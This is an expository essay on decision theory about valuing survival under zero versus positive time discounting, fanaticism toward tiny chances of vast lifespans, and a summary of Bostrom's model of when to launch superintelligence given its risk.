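# Valuing survival without discounting, and the pull of tiny chances of a very long future

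## Survival, time preference and expected value

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will result. The usual rule is to weight the value of each possible result by its probability and take the option with the highest average. Under this rule, an agent that cares about distant years as much as near ones, and for which more years are always better, may have to give up a long and certain life for a minute chance of a vastly longer one. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should make this trade or the rule is wrong, and the dispute also concerns the survival of humanity.

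An early comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, contains a simple version of the choice. Option A is a guaranteed 500 years of life, followed by death. Option B is a 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) chance of living forever, and otherwise death within ten seconds. One commenter would pick B if this were the only chance anyone got to set their lifespan, but in real life would probably decline both and use a natural lifespan to look for other ways of not dying. The commenter who posed the choice would pick A, thought any sensible person would, and compared picking B to following one's ideals off a cliff. This commenter added that someone who reasons their way to B should still choose it if the probability of death had a few hundred more nines.

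The thread belongs to Yudkowsky (2008), *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post mostly about another puzzle. In an aside, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, answers the argument that an agent must put an upper limit on what it values or be open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. He replies that nobody should change what they value to suit a theory of choice, and that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". He says there is no finite number of years N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). The commenter granted that most people might agree. That is plausible, because both gambles offer the same 80.0001% chance of surviving at all, whereas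 options A and B offer different chances.

### Prospects, expected value and utility

An outcome is one way that things could turn out, here usually a number of years lived. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so option A is a prospect with one outcome and option B is a prospect with two. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, lean towards reading such probabilities as measures of what an agent has reason to believe, not as physical chances. This reading matters for survival because nobody can measure the chance of immortality by repeating the trial 100 billion times.

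The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the values are years of life, the sum is the expected lifespan. In an example from the LessWrong post *How much should we value life?*, a 10% chance of living 100,000 years yields an expectation of 10,000 years. If the other 90% brings an ordinary 50 years, the full sum is 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 10,045 years. This average is a poor forecast of how long any one person will live, because nine people in ten die after 50 years and nobody lives for 10,045.

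Years need not be the right measure of value, however. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and it is the expectation of these numbers that the agent maximises. The numbers may be proportional to years lived. They may instead follow a concave function, on which each further year adds less than the one before, or a bounded function, which never passes some ceiling. People often run concave and bounded together, and for the choice between A and B the difference decides everything. Suppose that death within ten seconds counts as zero, and ask how long a finite life a chance of 10⁻¹¹ must offer in order to match 500 certain years:

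| Utility of *y* years | Utility of 500 years | Lifespan that a 10⁻¹¹ chance must offer |
|---|---|---|
| *y* (proportional) | 500 | 50 trillion years |
| log₁₀(1 + *y*) (concave, no ceiling) | 2.7 | a number of years with about 270 billion digits |
| *y*/(*y* + 100) (concave, ceiling of 1) | 0.83 | no lifespan is long enough |

Under logarithmic value, a long shot must offer an enormously longer future to be worth taking, but a finite length is still enough. The mathematician Karl Menger made a similar point about money. If prizes grow fast enough, the expected logarithm of wealth also grows without limit, and Menger concluded that utility must be bounded. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) finds his argument flawed, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and an agent with logarithmic utility will never pay a price that could bankrupt it. Applied to survival, this has a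 rather strange result, since an agent that valued its life by the plain logarithm of its length would refuse any risk of instant death, for any prize. Adding one to the number of years before taking the logarithm, as in the table, removes that refusal, and a tiny chance of a long enough future can again be worth the risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe two views of what utility numbers mean. On the first, there are independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another, and the numbers represent those facts. A ceiling on utility is then a claim about the worth of extra years. On the second view, which they associate with the philosopher John Broome, "how much better" is ambiguous until expected value theory gives it a meaning. A ceiling then means little more than that the agent declines certain gambles, so it can hardly explain why the agent should decline them.

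Unbounded utility also differs from infinite utility. Yudkowsky took his preference about the googolplex to imply that his utility function is unbounded. It implies this only if an endless life is worth no more than the limit that the values of ever longer finite lives approach. An agent that valued every finite life below 1 and an endless life at 2 would share his preference but have a bounded utility function. Infinite utility need not be unbounded either. In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, a long and happy life may have infinite utility and still be the best thing there is.

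### Patience and the discount rate

The value of a year may also depend on when it comes. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive and the possibility that tastes will change. It uses "time preference" only for preferring utility now to utility later. Pure time preference means caring less about a good only because it comes later. One way to isolate it, which the paper draws from the economist Irving Fisher, is to compare two periods in which a person consumes the same amount, so that expecting to be richer later cannot explain the preference.

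Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model in 1937, without endorsing it as a guide to how people ought to choose. It gives the utility of a period *k* years ahead a weight of 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ, where ρ is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later utility counts for less. At 1%, a year of life a century away has about 0.37 of the weight of a year now, and a year five centuries away has about 0.007. At 0%, which is called zero discounting, every year has a weight of 1.

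In economics, a high time preference means impatience, as in someone who skips pension contributions to spend the money today. Read literally, "infinite time preference" would describe an agent who gave no weight to anything after the present moment. But the phrase has no settled technical use and can easily be taken to mean unlimited patience, for which "zero discounting" is a clearer term.

An agent with a zero discount rate can still account for the danger that later years will never come. The encyclopedia article *Time Preference* treats discounting for uncertainty as plainly reasonable and says the philosophical dispute is about pure time preference. In the choice between A and B, the probabilities already include the danger, so an agent that also discounted later years because it might be dead by then would count the same danger twice. Some writers use "discount rate" to cover both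 uncertainty and pure time preference. The essay *the discount rate is not zero* bases its case for a positive rate on the possibility that future generations will never exist, and a reader with no pure time preference can accept that case.

Zero discounting also doesn't settle how much a longer life is worth. It makes 100 years of life that begin today as valuable as 100 equally good years that begin after a dreamless sleep of a million years. But a perfectly patient agent could still deny that 200 years are twice as good as 100. The standard model without discounting implies that they are, if the years are of equal quality, because it treats the value of a stretch of time as the sum of the values of its parts. Frederick and colleagues remark that economists have rarely discussed this assumption and that its implications are far from innocuous.

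### Three things that "surviving as long as possible" can mean

An agent that wants to survive as long as possible might seek the longest expected lifespan, the best chance of reaching some fixed date, or the best chance of surviving forever. These aims can favor different choices among the offers below. The finite offers come from a story by Beckstead and Thomas, in which the devil tempts a dying person with successively longer lives, each at slightly worse odds. The last offer is option B.

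| Offer | Expected lifespan | Chance of living 100 more years | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, probability 0.999 | 9.99 years | 0 | 0 |
| 100 years, probability 0.998 | 99.8 years | 0.998 | 0 |
| 1,000 years, probability 0.997 | 997 years | 0.997 | 0 |
| Forever, probability 10⁻¹¹ | infinite | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

An agent that only wants to survive the next century should take the 100 years, because choosing the 1,000 years would lower its chance of doing so by a tenth of a percentage point, and it has no use for the other 900. The 1,000 years give the longest expected lifespan of the finite offers. An agent that cares only about surviving forever has no reason to prefer one finite offer to another, and it chooses option B.

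*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a more ordinary case, in which a patient can do nothing and die within weeks, or undergo surgery that brings either a long and happy life or death on the operating table. Suppose the patient has three weeks left and could gain 30 years. Even a 1% chance of success then gives an expected lifespan of about 110 days, against 21 days without surgery. A patient who wants the longest expected lifespan should therefore have the surgery, though one who wants above all to attend a daughter's wedding next Saturday should not. So trading a safe short life for a risky long one is not absurd in general, and if anything is wrong with option B, it must be that it takes this trade too far.

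Ranking by expected lifespan and ranking by the chance of never ending give the same result for option B, since any chance of living forever, however small, makes the expected lifespan infinite. The rankings differ again when several offers include such a chance, because expected lifespan is infinite for both a 10⁻¹¹ chance of living forever and a certainty of it, though the certainty is obviously better. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a finer scale on which the value of a chance at an infinite prize is proportional to its probability. On that scale too, any positive chance of the infinite prize beats every gamble over finite ones. The argument for option B therefore depends heavily on the prize being infinite, and it is easier to judge when the lifespans are vast but finite.

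### The argument in four premises

The case for the long shot can be set out like this:

Premise 1: A year of survival counts the same whenever the agent lives it.

Premise 2: More years always add value, and without limit. For any lifespan, some longer one is worth any chosen multiple of it.

Premise 3: One prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher expected value.

The fourth premise is that the agent can give up a good and much safer prospect for a real but tiny chance of a vast lifespan.

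Conclusion: The agent should give up the safer prospect.

"Vast" here means that the long life is worth more than 1/*p* times the expected value of the prospect the agent gives up for it, where *p* is the chance of getting it. Unlimited value and ranking by expected value together imply fanaticism, the view that any sure finite good is worse than a chance, however small, of some large enough finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. Giving later years equal weight makes it plausible that survival has unlimited value, and because the chance of a very long life is real, fanaticism applies to an actual choice as well as to imaginary bets. The economist Robert Aumann argued against unbounded utilities on the grounds that they would imply that, for any chance, however slim, some prize is good enough that a person would swap a long and happy life for that chance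 of winning it, with death otherwise.

Defenders of pure time preference deny that later years count equally. If they are right, the premise of unlimited value also fails, because at any constant positive discount rate an endless run of equally good years adds up to a finite total. Someone who accepts zero discounting can still hold that the value of survival has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for a classic statement of this view about one's own life. They are sceptical of it there and find it less plausible for other goods. The view requires more than each extra year adding less than the last, since the total can still grow without limit, as the logarithm in the first table does.

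Critics of ranking prospects by expected value keep the value assigned to years of survival but change how an agent should weigh them. Some give extra weight to bad outcomes, and others would have the agent ignore probabilities below some threshold. Infinite lifespans raise another problem, because infinite expected values may fail to rank prospects that plainly differ.

The remaining claim is that the chance is real. A thought experiment can stipulate this, but outside one, a person may doubt that any such offer exists, or suspect that the probability of a lifespan falls as fast as its length grows. A constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of dying each year, is enough to rule out living forever. The commenter who would really have looked for other routes to immortality was also objecting to this claim, by refusing to believe that A and B are the only options.

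The Lifespan Dilemma is a version of the choice that leads the agent to the long shot by small steps. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky see only two ways out, which are to adopt a bounded utility function or to give up expected utility maximisation. Their list is shorter because the dilemma fixes the chances, and because discounting at a constant rate is one way to get a bounded function. Both options have a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent which rejects fanaticism, and whose rankings are transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z), must accept timidity, which means that in some cases it may turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight fall in the probability of getting anything.

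## Reasons for and against discounting future years

The argument for the long shot assumes that a year of survival counts the same whenever the agent lives it. This covers two claims that people often defend together. The prudential claim is that a person should care as much about a year at the end of her life as about the coming one. The moral claim is that a person's life matters no less because it begins later than someone else's. Someone choosing between 500 certain years and a tiny chance of living forever needs only the prudential claim, while a government deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction needs the moral one.

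An argument for discounting one's own future need not support discounting in public policy, and people's attitudes to the two also differ. *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) cites a survey in which people who were more impatient about their own rewards were less inclined to discount the future in public policy. Another survey found no link between personal patience and support for four future-oriented policies. Lloyd adds that nobody yet knows how robust these results are.

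### The case for counting all years equally

The classic view about a single life, stated by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and later endorsed by John Rawls, is that a rational person has an impartial concern for all parts of her life. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* finds much the same idea in Spinoza and Adam Smith. Rawls allowed a person to give less weight to a distant benefit because it is less certain or because her capacity to enjoy it will have changed, but not to prefer a smaller good to a greater one merely because it comes sooner.

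Those who give all years equal weight usually explain impatience as a mistake. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event in the present. If impatience comes from this, it is not evidence that later years are worth less.

A person offered 100,000 years of life might object that by the end she would have forgotten everyone she now knows and most of what she now cares about. That may well be a good reason to care less about the last years, but it isn't pure time preference, because it wouldn't apply to someone whose memories and character lasted, and it would apply even to next week for someone about to lose them.

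Sidgwick wrote that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, though later in the same paper he worked out what follows if a community discounts anyway. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, regard such discounting as discrimination by date of birth. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that starts today.

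Governments use a social discount rate to give less weight to a policy's later costs and benefits. In the best-known attack on this practice, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) argued that remoteness in time does not justify caring less about an effect. *Chasing Infinities*, a blog post that ultimately accepts a zero rate, quotes his example of a person who has just turned 21 and must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a rate of 1% a year, a harm today counts about 440 million times as much as the same harm 2,000 years from now. Cleopatra was therefore right to choose the dessert unless an early death is more than 440 million times as bad as going without it. At 5%, by the post's arithmetic, saving ten lives now is worth as much as saving 393 billion lives in 500 years.

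Most moral philosophers who have written on the subject agree with Parfit. Lloyd disagrees but gives a long list of people who agree, including the economist Tyler Cowen, Parfit's co-author on a later paper.

Economists sometimes reply that people are impatient, as interest rates show. Chichilnisky and colleagues answer that a person's impatience about her own life cannot justify treating other people differently because they are born decades later. Interest rates also reflect more than impatience. In the standard formula, the discount rate on future consumption is r = ρ + θg, where ρ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is zero, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, a government should still discount future consumption at 2%, because richer people gain less from an extra pound. The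 lower value of an extra pound to richer people is no reason to value a year of their lives less than a year of a poorer person's.

Consistency over time also doesn't settle whether to discount. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent who keeps reconsidering its plans can be sure of sticking to them only if it discounts at a constant rate. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $120 next week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a year away. Unless she sticks to her first decision, she will take the $100 when the year is up. Strotz's result is a reason to reject a rate that falls with distance in time, but it isn't a reason to prefer 2% to 0%, since both are constant.

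### Koopmans and Diamond on endless futures

The most technical argument for a positive rate concerns futures that never end. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Koopmans set out simple conditions on preferences between infinite streams of consumption and proved that they imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. One condition is sensitivity, which requires that improving one period and worsening none makes the stream better. Another is continuity, which requires that a very small change in a stream does not make it jump in the ranking. Peter Diamond argued in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking of all infinite streams can both meet such conditions and treat every period equally.

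The conflict appears in an endless life with one good year, where every other year is neutral and counts as zero. An agent that treats all years equally values this life the same whether the good year is the first, the thousandth or the billionth. But as the good year moves later, the life matches an entirely neutral life for longer, so in one natural sense it gets closer to that neutral life. If the ranking must be continuous in this sense, a life with one good year can be no better than a life with none. Sensitivity, however, requires it to be better. An agent that discounts avoids the contradiction because the good year loses value each time it moves later, until it is worth almost nothing.

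Under the kind of continuity used here, a life that is neutral for a billion years and then contains a good year counts as close to a neutral life. That is true only if distant years already matter less, so I find it hard to see why someone without pure time preference should accept the condition.

 Economists have proved related results from other conditions, though, so this objection does not dispose of the problem.

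The results also apply only to infinite streams. An agent can add up the years of any finite life with equal weights, whether there are 80 or 10⁸⁰. So the results give someone with a tiny chance of a vast but finite lifespan no reason to discount. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that Koopmans was thinking of an individual consumer, and gave this consumer an endless future to avoid the complications of ageing and death. They add that Diamond has since argued against using this line of work to decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

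### The demand on the present

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike but still accepted a positive discount rate. He called Koopmans's argument "crushing" and restated it as a problem about saving. Suppose that only the first generation can invest, and that whatever it gives up brings a small gain in every later year, forever. A loss of 1,000 units now might bring 0.01 units a year. The gains would equal the loss after 100,000 years and ten times the loss after a million. Without discounting, the investment is worth making however small the yearly gain, and a larger investment is always better, until the first generation saves almost its whole income. A patient agent with an endless future may also have reason to put off its enjoyments forever. At a discount rate of 1%, all the future gains together are worth 1 unit today, and any rate above 0.001%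 makes the investment a bad one.

Arrow's second argument does not depend on saving approaching 100%. He thought it morally unacceptable to demand very high savings from any generation, and zero discounting seemed to him to require them. Ramsey had already found that it implied high savings. Under his rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and the highest enjoyment obtainable, which he called bliss. In his illustration, bliss is worth 8 units of utility a year. A family that has an income of £500 and spends £200 gets 3 units, 5 short of bliss. At that level of spending, an extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a unit. The family should therefore save the other £300, since 300 times a sixtieth is 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

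But Ramsey's family saves 60% of its income rather than all of it, leaving £200 to spend, because he assumed a limit to how much people can enjoy in a year, so the gains from further saving eventually run out. How much a patient community should save therefore depends heavily on what extra consumption is worth to people who already have plenty.

Discounting is also an odd response to the complaint that the present generation has to give up too much. The obvious response is to limit how much it has to give up, which doesn't reduce the value placed on later lives. Discounting does reduce that value, so it lets the present generation ignore a distant disaster even when preventing it would require almost no sacrifice.

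The complaint is even weaker within a single life, where the person who goes without at 30 is the person who benefits at 90. The long shot involves a different kind of sacrifice, because someone who takes it will almost certainly die at once and have no later self to benefit. If this seems too much to ask, the reason is the risk, not the discount rate.

### Favouring people who are near in time

Another defence of discounting holds that nearness in time can create special obligations, much as family, friendship or shared nationality can. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many of the people he asked thought it right to stop the first, and Lloyd argues that they may be correct. The person in the bunker and the people threatened in five days can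 still influence nearly all the same events. The people threatened in 70 years cannot influence the decades in between, so they share less of a common moral burden with the person in the bunker.

Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* also defends pure time preference by appeal to partiality between generations. As Lloyd describes the argument, people now alive have a stronger duty to care for their closer kin than for remote descendants. Distance in time is then a proxy for distance in kinship, whereas Lloyd wants distance in time to matter by itself.

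An appeal to kinship is hard to reconcile with discounting, which gives people's children and grandchildren less weight than the people themselves. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so a policy that discounts future utility also disfavours young people who are already alive. At 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, it values the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as highly as that of their children and four times as highly as that of their grandchildren.

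Survey answers do not clearly favour either side. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2%. Frederick suspected that the question had led respondents to think later lives should count for less, and that they doubted whether the distant benefits would arrive. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one.

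This reply limits how well his defence works against the long shot. The premise about later years concerns their value, which a view about duties to other people can leave unchanged. Such a view applies even less to a person's own later years, and Lloyd accepts that impatience about one's own future is easier to explain away as a failure of imagination.

Lloyd also concedes that, under any constant positive discount rate, there is some date so remote that saving one person today would take priority over saving a billion people then. He finds this extremely implausible and concludes that the weight of later lives must level off somewhere above zero, even though the resulting duties are inconsistent over time. If years of survival are discounted in this way and their weight never falls below a tenth, a million future years count for at least 100,000 present ones, and the total still grows without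 limit. Making the lifespan offered by the long shot ten times as long would be enough to offset the discount.

### Weighting years by the chance of reaching them

Sidgwick, like most defenders of equal treatment, still allowed for the chance that later years never come. The economist Menahem Yaari analysed the case of a consumer who does not know when she will die. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, and later the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, applied the idea to society. Each year's weight is the probability that the person or civilisation will still exist. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, that is 0.90 after a century, 0.37 after 1,000 years and about 0.00005 after 10,000. Pure time preference at 0.1% a year gives almost the same weights, but if astronomers ruled out an asteroid strike, the survival weights would rise and those from pure time preference would not change.

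Peter Hammond, Graciela Chichilnisky and Nicholas Stern justify this method on grounds of fairness. They imagine an impartial benefactor who judges a policy as if she had an equal chance of being any person affected by it. With infinitely many people, equal chances are impossible because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. So they give her an equal chance of being each person, conditional on humanity surviving long enough for that person's generation to exist. Maximising her expected utility then means adding up everyone's utility, weighted by the probability of survival.

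The method works under two main conditions: the expected total number of people who ever live must be finite, and each person's utility must have upper and lower limits. The paper also sets the utility of never existing at zero. The first condition can fail even if eventual extinction is certain. With 100 million births a year and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected number of future births is about 100 billion. If births grew by 0.2% a year, growth would outpace the risk and the expected number would be infinite.

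The second condition applies to a person's whole life, so anyone who accepts it already rejects the long shot for a single life, even without discounting. The limit does not apply in the same way to humanity, because the number of people can keep growing even if the value of each life is limited.

Hammond and his colleagues also assume that human choices have a negligible effect on the hazards on which their weights are based. But an agent deciding whether to take a long shot is choosing between survival probabilities, so weighting years by those probabilities just calculates expected value. With a 10⁻¹¹ chance of living 10²⁰ years, each of those years gets a weight of 10⁻¹¹, and together they are still worth a billion certain years.

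Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber found that a planner who is averse to catastrophe can have a discount rate well above the annual probability of the world ending. Suppose that a planner has no pure time preference and scores a whole history by its total welfare, but each further year of civilisation adds 1% less to the score than the year before. If the planner knew when the world would end, a benefit would count equally in any year before that date, because it would add the same amount to the total. When the date is uncertain, an early benefit counts for more because it also occurs in histories that end soon, where adding to the total raises the score most, while a late benefit occurs only in long histories. If the world has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the weight of a year then falls by about 1.1% a year, eleven times the hazard rate.

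## How the discount rate changes the risk worth taking

Even a low discount rate greatly reduces the risk of death that an agent should accept for a much longer life. The economist Bryan Caplan posed a gamble that illustrates this (Econlib, 2008). You live forever at your current age with probability *p*, and otherwise you die at once, without pain. Caplan asks how low *p* could go before you would refuse. Because people's happiness is fairly flat over time, he thinks expected utility theory tells him to accept a very tiny *p*. But he can't easily say that he would accept anything below a third, and even if he were fully selfish, he wouldn't be enthusiastic at a half.

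Caplan's main explanation is that the people he cares about would suffer much more from his sudden death than they would gain from his immortality. That can't explain why the selfish Caplan hesitates. One of his readers suggested discounting as a reason, and estimated that a healthy 20-year-old would need a discount rate below 3% to accept the gamble with a 50% chance of immortality, and below 1% to accept it with a 20% chance.

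### What a life is worth at a constant hazard rate

Suppose that a person faces the same hazard rate *m* at all times. The chance that she is still alive after *t* years is e^(−*mt*). If she also discounts at a yearly rate *r*, a year of life that far ahead has a weight of e^(−*rt*). Here *r* stands for pure time preference alone. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(*m* + *r*)*t*), and adding this up over all future time gives the value of her remaining life:

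V = 1/(*m* + *r*)

With no discounting, this is 1/*m*, her expected lifespan. A hazard rate of 2.5% a year gives 40 years. If she discounts at 3%, the same life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years at full weight. An endless life has a hazard rate of zero and is worth 1/*r*, which at 3% is about 33 years. So someone with an ordinary discount rate values immortality at less than twice the life she already has.

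She should therefore take Caplan's gamble when *p* is greater than *r*/(*m* + *r*). If she has 40 years left, *p* must be at least 0.55 at a discount rate of 3% and at least 0.29 at 1%. Refusing any *p* below a third corresponds to a rate of 1.25%, and refusing any below a half to 2.5%, so the reader's estimates were about right. Modest impatience is enough to explain Caplan's hesitation, but he might also dislike risking his life or doubt that the later years would be good.

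As the discount rate approaches zero, the lowest acceptable *p* does too, but the rate has to be extremely low before a very small chance is worth taking. A person with 40 years left would accept a 1 in 100 billion chance of living forever only if their constant discount rate were below 0.000000000025% a year, which is far lower than even a very patient person's rate.

### The largest risk worth taking

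Most real gambles with one's life, such as surgery, offer a lower risk of death afterwards and not immortality. Suppose that an agent can keep its present hazard rate *m*₀, or accept an immediate risk *x* of death and then, if it survives, face a lower hazard rate *m*₁. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − *x*)/(*m*₁ + *r*) is greater than 1/(*m*₀ + *r*), which simplifies to:

*x* < (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

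The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies the undiscounted version to artificial intelligence. His "superintelligence" is an AI system that could speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, but might also kill everyone. Bostrom asks how launching it would change the life expectancy of people already alive. Without it, he assumes they would live another 40 years on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. If it goes well, he assumes they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

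A launch then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of universal death, *x*, below about 97%. Bostrom compares such a launch to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

The 97% depends on both the length of the later life and the absence of discounting. If a successful launch gave people 60 years in place of 40, Bostrom's threshold would be only 33%. He doesn't print thresholds for this simple choice at other discount rates, but they follow from his hazard rates and the formula:

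| Discount rate | Largest risk worth taking for 60 years | For 1,400 years | For endless life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 97.1% | any risk below 100% |
| 1% | 23.8% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| 3% | 15.2% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 32.4% | 33.3% |

Bostrom's calculations are consistent with the 44%. He finds that at a discount rate of 3%, if the launch cannot become safer, people should launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never if it is 50%. The general launch threshold in his appendix also reduces to the formula above when safety never improves.

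At a 3% discount rate, replacing a life of 1,400 years with an endless one raises the acceptable risk by little more than one percentage point. Without discounting, the acceptable risk keeps rising as the life gets longer. A 1 in 35 chance of survival is worth taking for a life of 1,400 years, and a 1 in 25,000 chance is worth taking for a life of a million. The attraction of vast lifespans therefore depends almost entirely on a discount rate that is zero or extremely close to it.

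Discounting also makes the acceptable risk depend much more on age. At a zero rate, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 99.3% for 1,400 years, and someone with 60 years left up to 95.7%. At 3%, the limits fall to 76% and 34%. These figures are rough, since an old person's hazard rate rises every year, but they fit Bostrom's observation that the old and the sick have more reason than the young to want an early launch.

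### Waiting for better odds

A patient who expects surgeons to improve can put off the operation, at the risk of dying first. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk of a launch while people go on dying at 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *s*, it is *p*₀e^(−*st*) after *t* years. Without discounting, a person's expected remaining years are:

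E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*st*)) × 1/*m*₁

The first term is the expected number of years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. To include discounting, Bostrom adds the discount rate to both hazard rates wherever they set the value of a stretch of life. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

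(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *s*)

If the risk is already below this threshold, people should launch at once. When safety work achieves nothing, *s* is zero and the threshold is the same as before.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula without discounting gives a launch risk of 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. About 21% of the people now alive would have died by then. A person alive now would have about a 64% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

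Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of assumptions, including these:

| Risk now | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, later life twice as good | 3%, twice as good, concave utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | none | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 50% | 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
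| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

The discount rate hardly matters when safety improves quickly, because most of the danger has gone after a few years. But it can change the best choice from an immediate launch to a delay of decades when safety improves slowly. Some of these delays are absurd for a model that counts only the interests of people now alive. With a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year and a 3% discount rate, the best delay is 142 years, by which time about 97% of those people would be dead even if, as the model assumes, they don't age.

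Discounting has this effect because most of the benefit of a launch is extra centuries at the end of life, while the danger comes at the start. Caring less about distant years therefore reduces the possible gain but barely reduces the possible loss.

But discounting can also favour an earlier launch. Bostrom gives life after a successful launch a quality *q* times that of life now. If the later life is much better, waiting delays that improvement, and an impatient person minds the delay. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year and a later life twice as good, an agent with no time preference should wait 9.2 years, while one with a 3% discount rate should wait only 6.7 years.

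The best launch risk in this version is (*m*₀ + *r* − (*m*₁ + *r*)/*q*)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *s*), so a higher discount rate brings the launch forward whenever *q* is greater than 1 + (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/*s*. If risk falls by 10% a year, later life must be more than 1.23 times as good as life now to meet this condition. If risk falls by 1% a year, it must be more than 3.4 times as good, and if safety never improves, no difference in quality is enough. The claim that impatient people should be more cautious therefore holds for a gamble that only lengthens life but often fails for one that also improves it.

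Concave utility makes the agent more cautious. As Bostrom remarks, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000. He models this by raising the number of discounted, quality-weighted years to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. An agent with this utility function accepts such a gamble only if the chance of doubling its remaining years is at least 60%.

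In the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, that amount of risk aversion lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%, whereas a 3% discount rate lowers it to 44%. The two together lower it to 35%. Like the logarithm, the power function grows without limit, so without discounting, a long enough life can still make up for any risk short of certain death.

### When only the chance of success matters

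Bostrom finds that making the later life 1,000 times as good as life now affects the best launch date only slightly more than a modest improvement does. Once the later life is good enough, the years before it matter little by comparison, and the agent's main concern is to reach it.

This holds for any choice in which all the options offer a chance at the same enormous prize. An option's expected value is *pV* + *R*, where *V* is the value of the prize, *p* is the option's chance of reaching it, and *R* is the expected value of everything else the option provides. If option 1 has the better chance of reaching the prize, it has the higher expected value when (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* is greater than *R*₂ − *R*₁. A large enough *V* makes that true, however small the difference between the chances.

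Suppose one treatment gives a 60% chance of a very long life and otherwise kills the patient immediately. Another gives a 59% chance of the same long life, and if it fails, the patient still lives for 40 years. Those 40 years add 0.41 × 40 = 16.4 expected years to the second treatment. The first treatment's extra percentage point adds more than this once the long life exceeds 1,640 years. If the long life is a million years, the first treatment gives almost 10,000 more expected years than the second.

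The shape of the utility function then matters much less. An agent that values every year equally and one with concave utility will both choose the option more likely to succeed, provided each values the prize so much that everything else is negligible.

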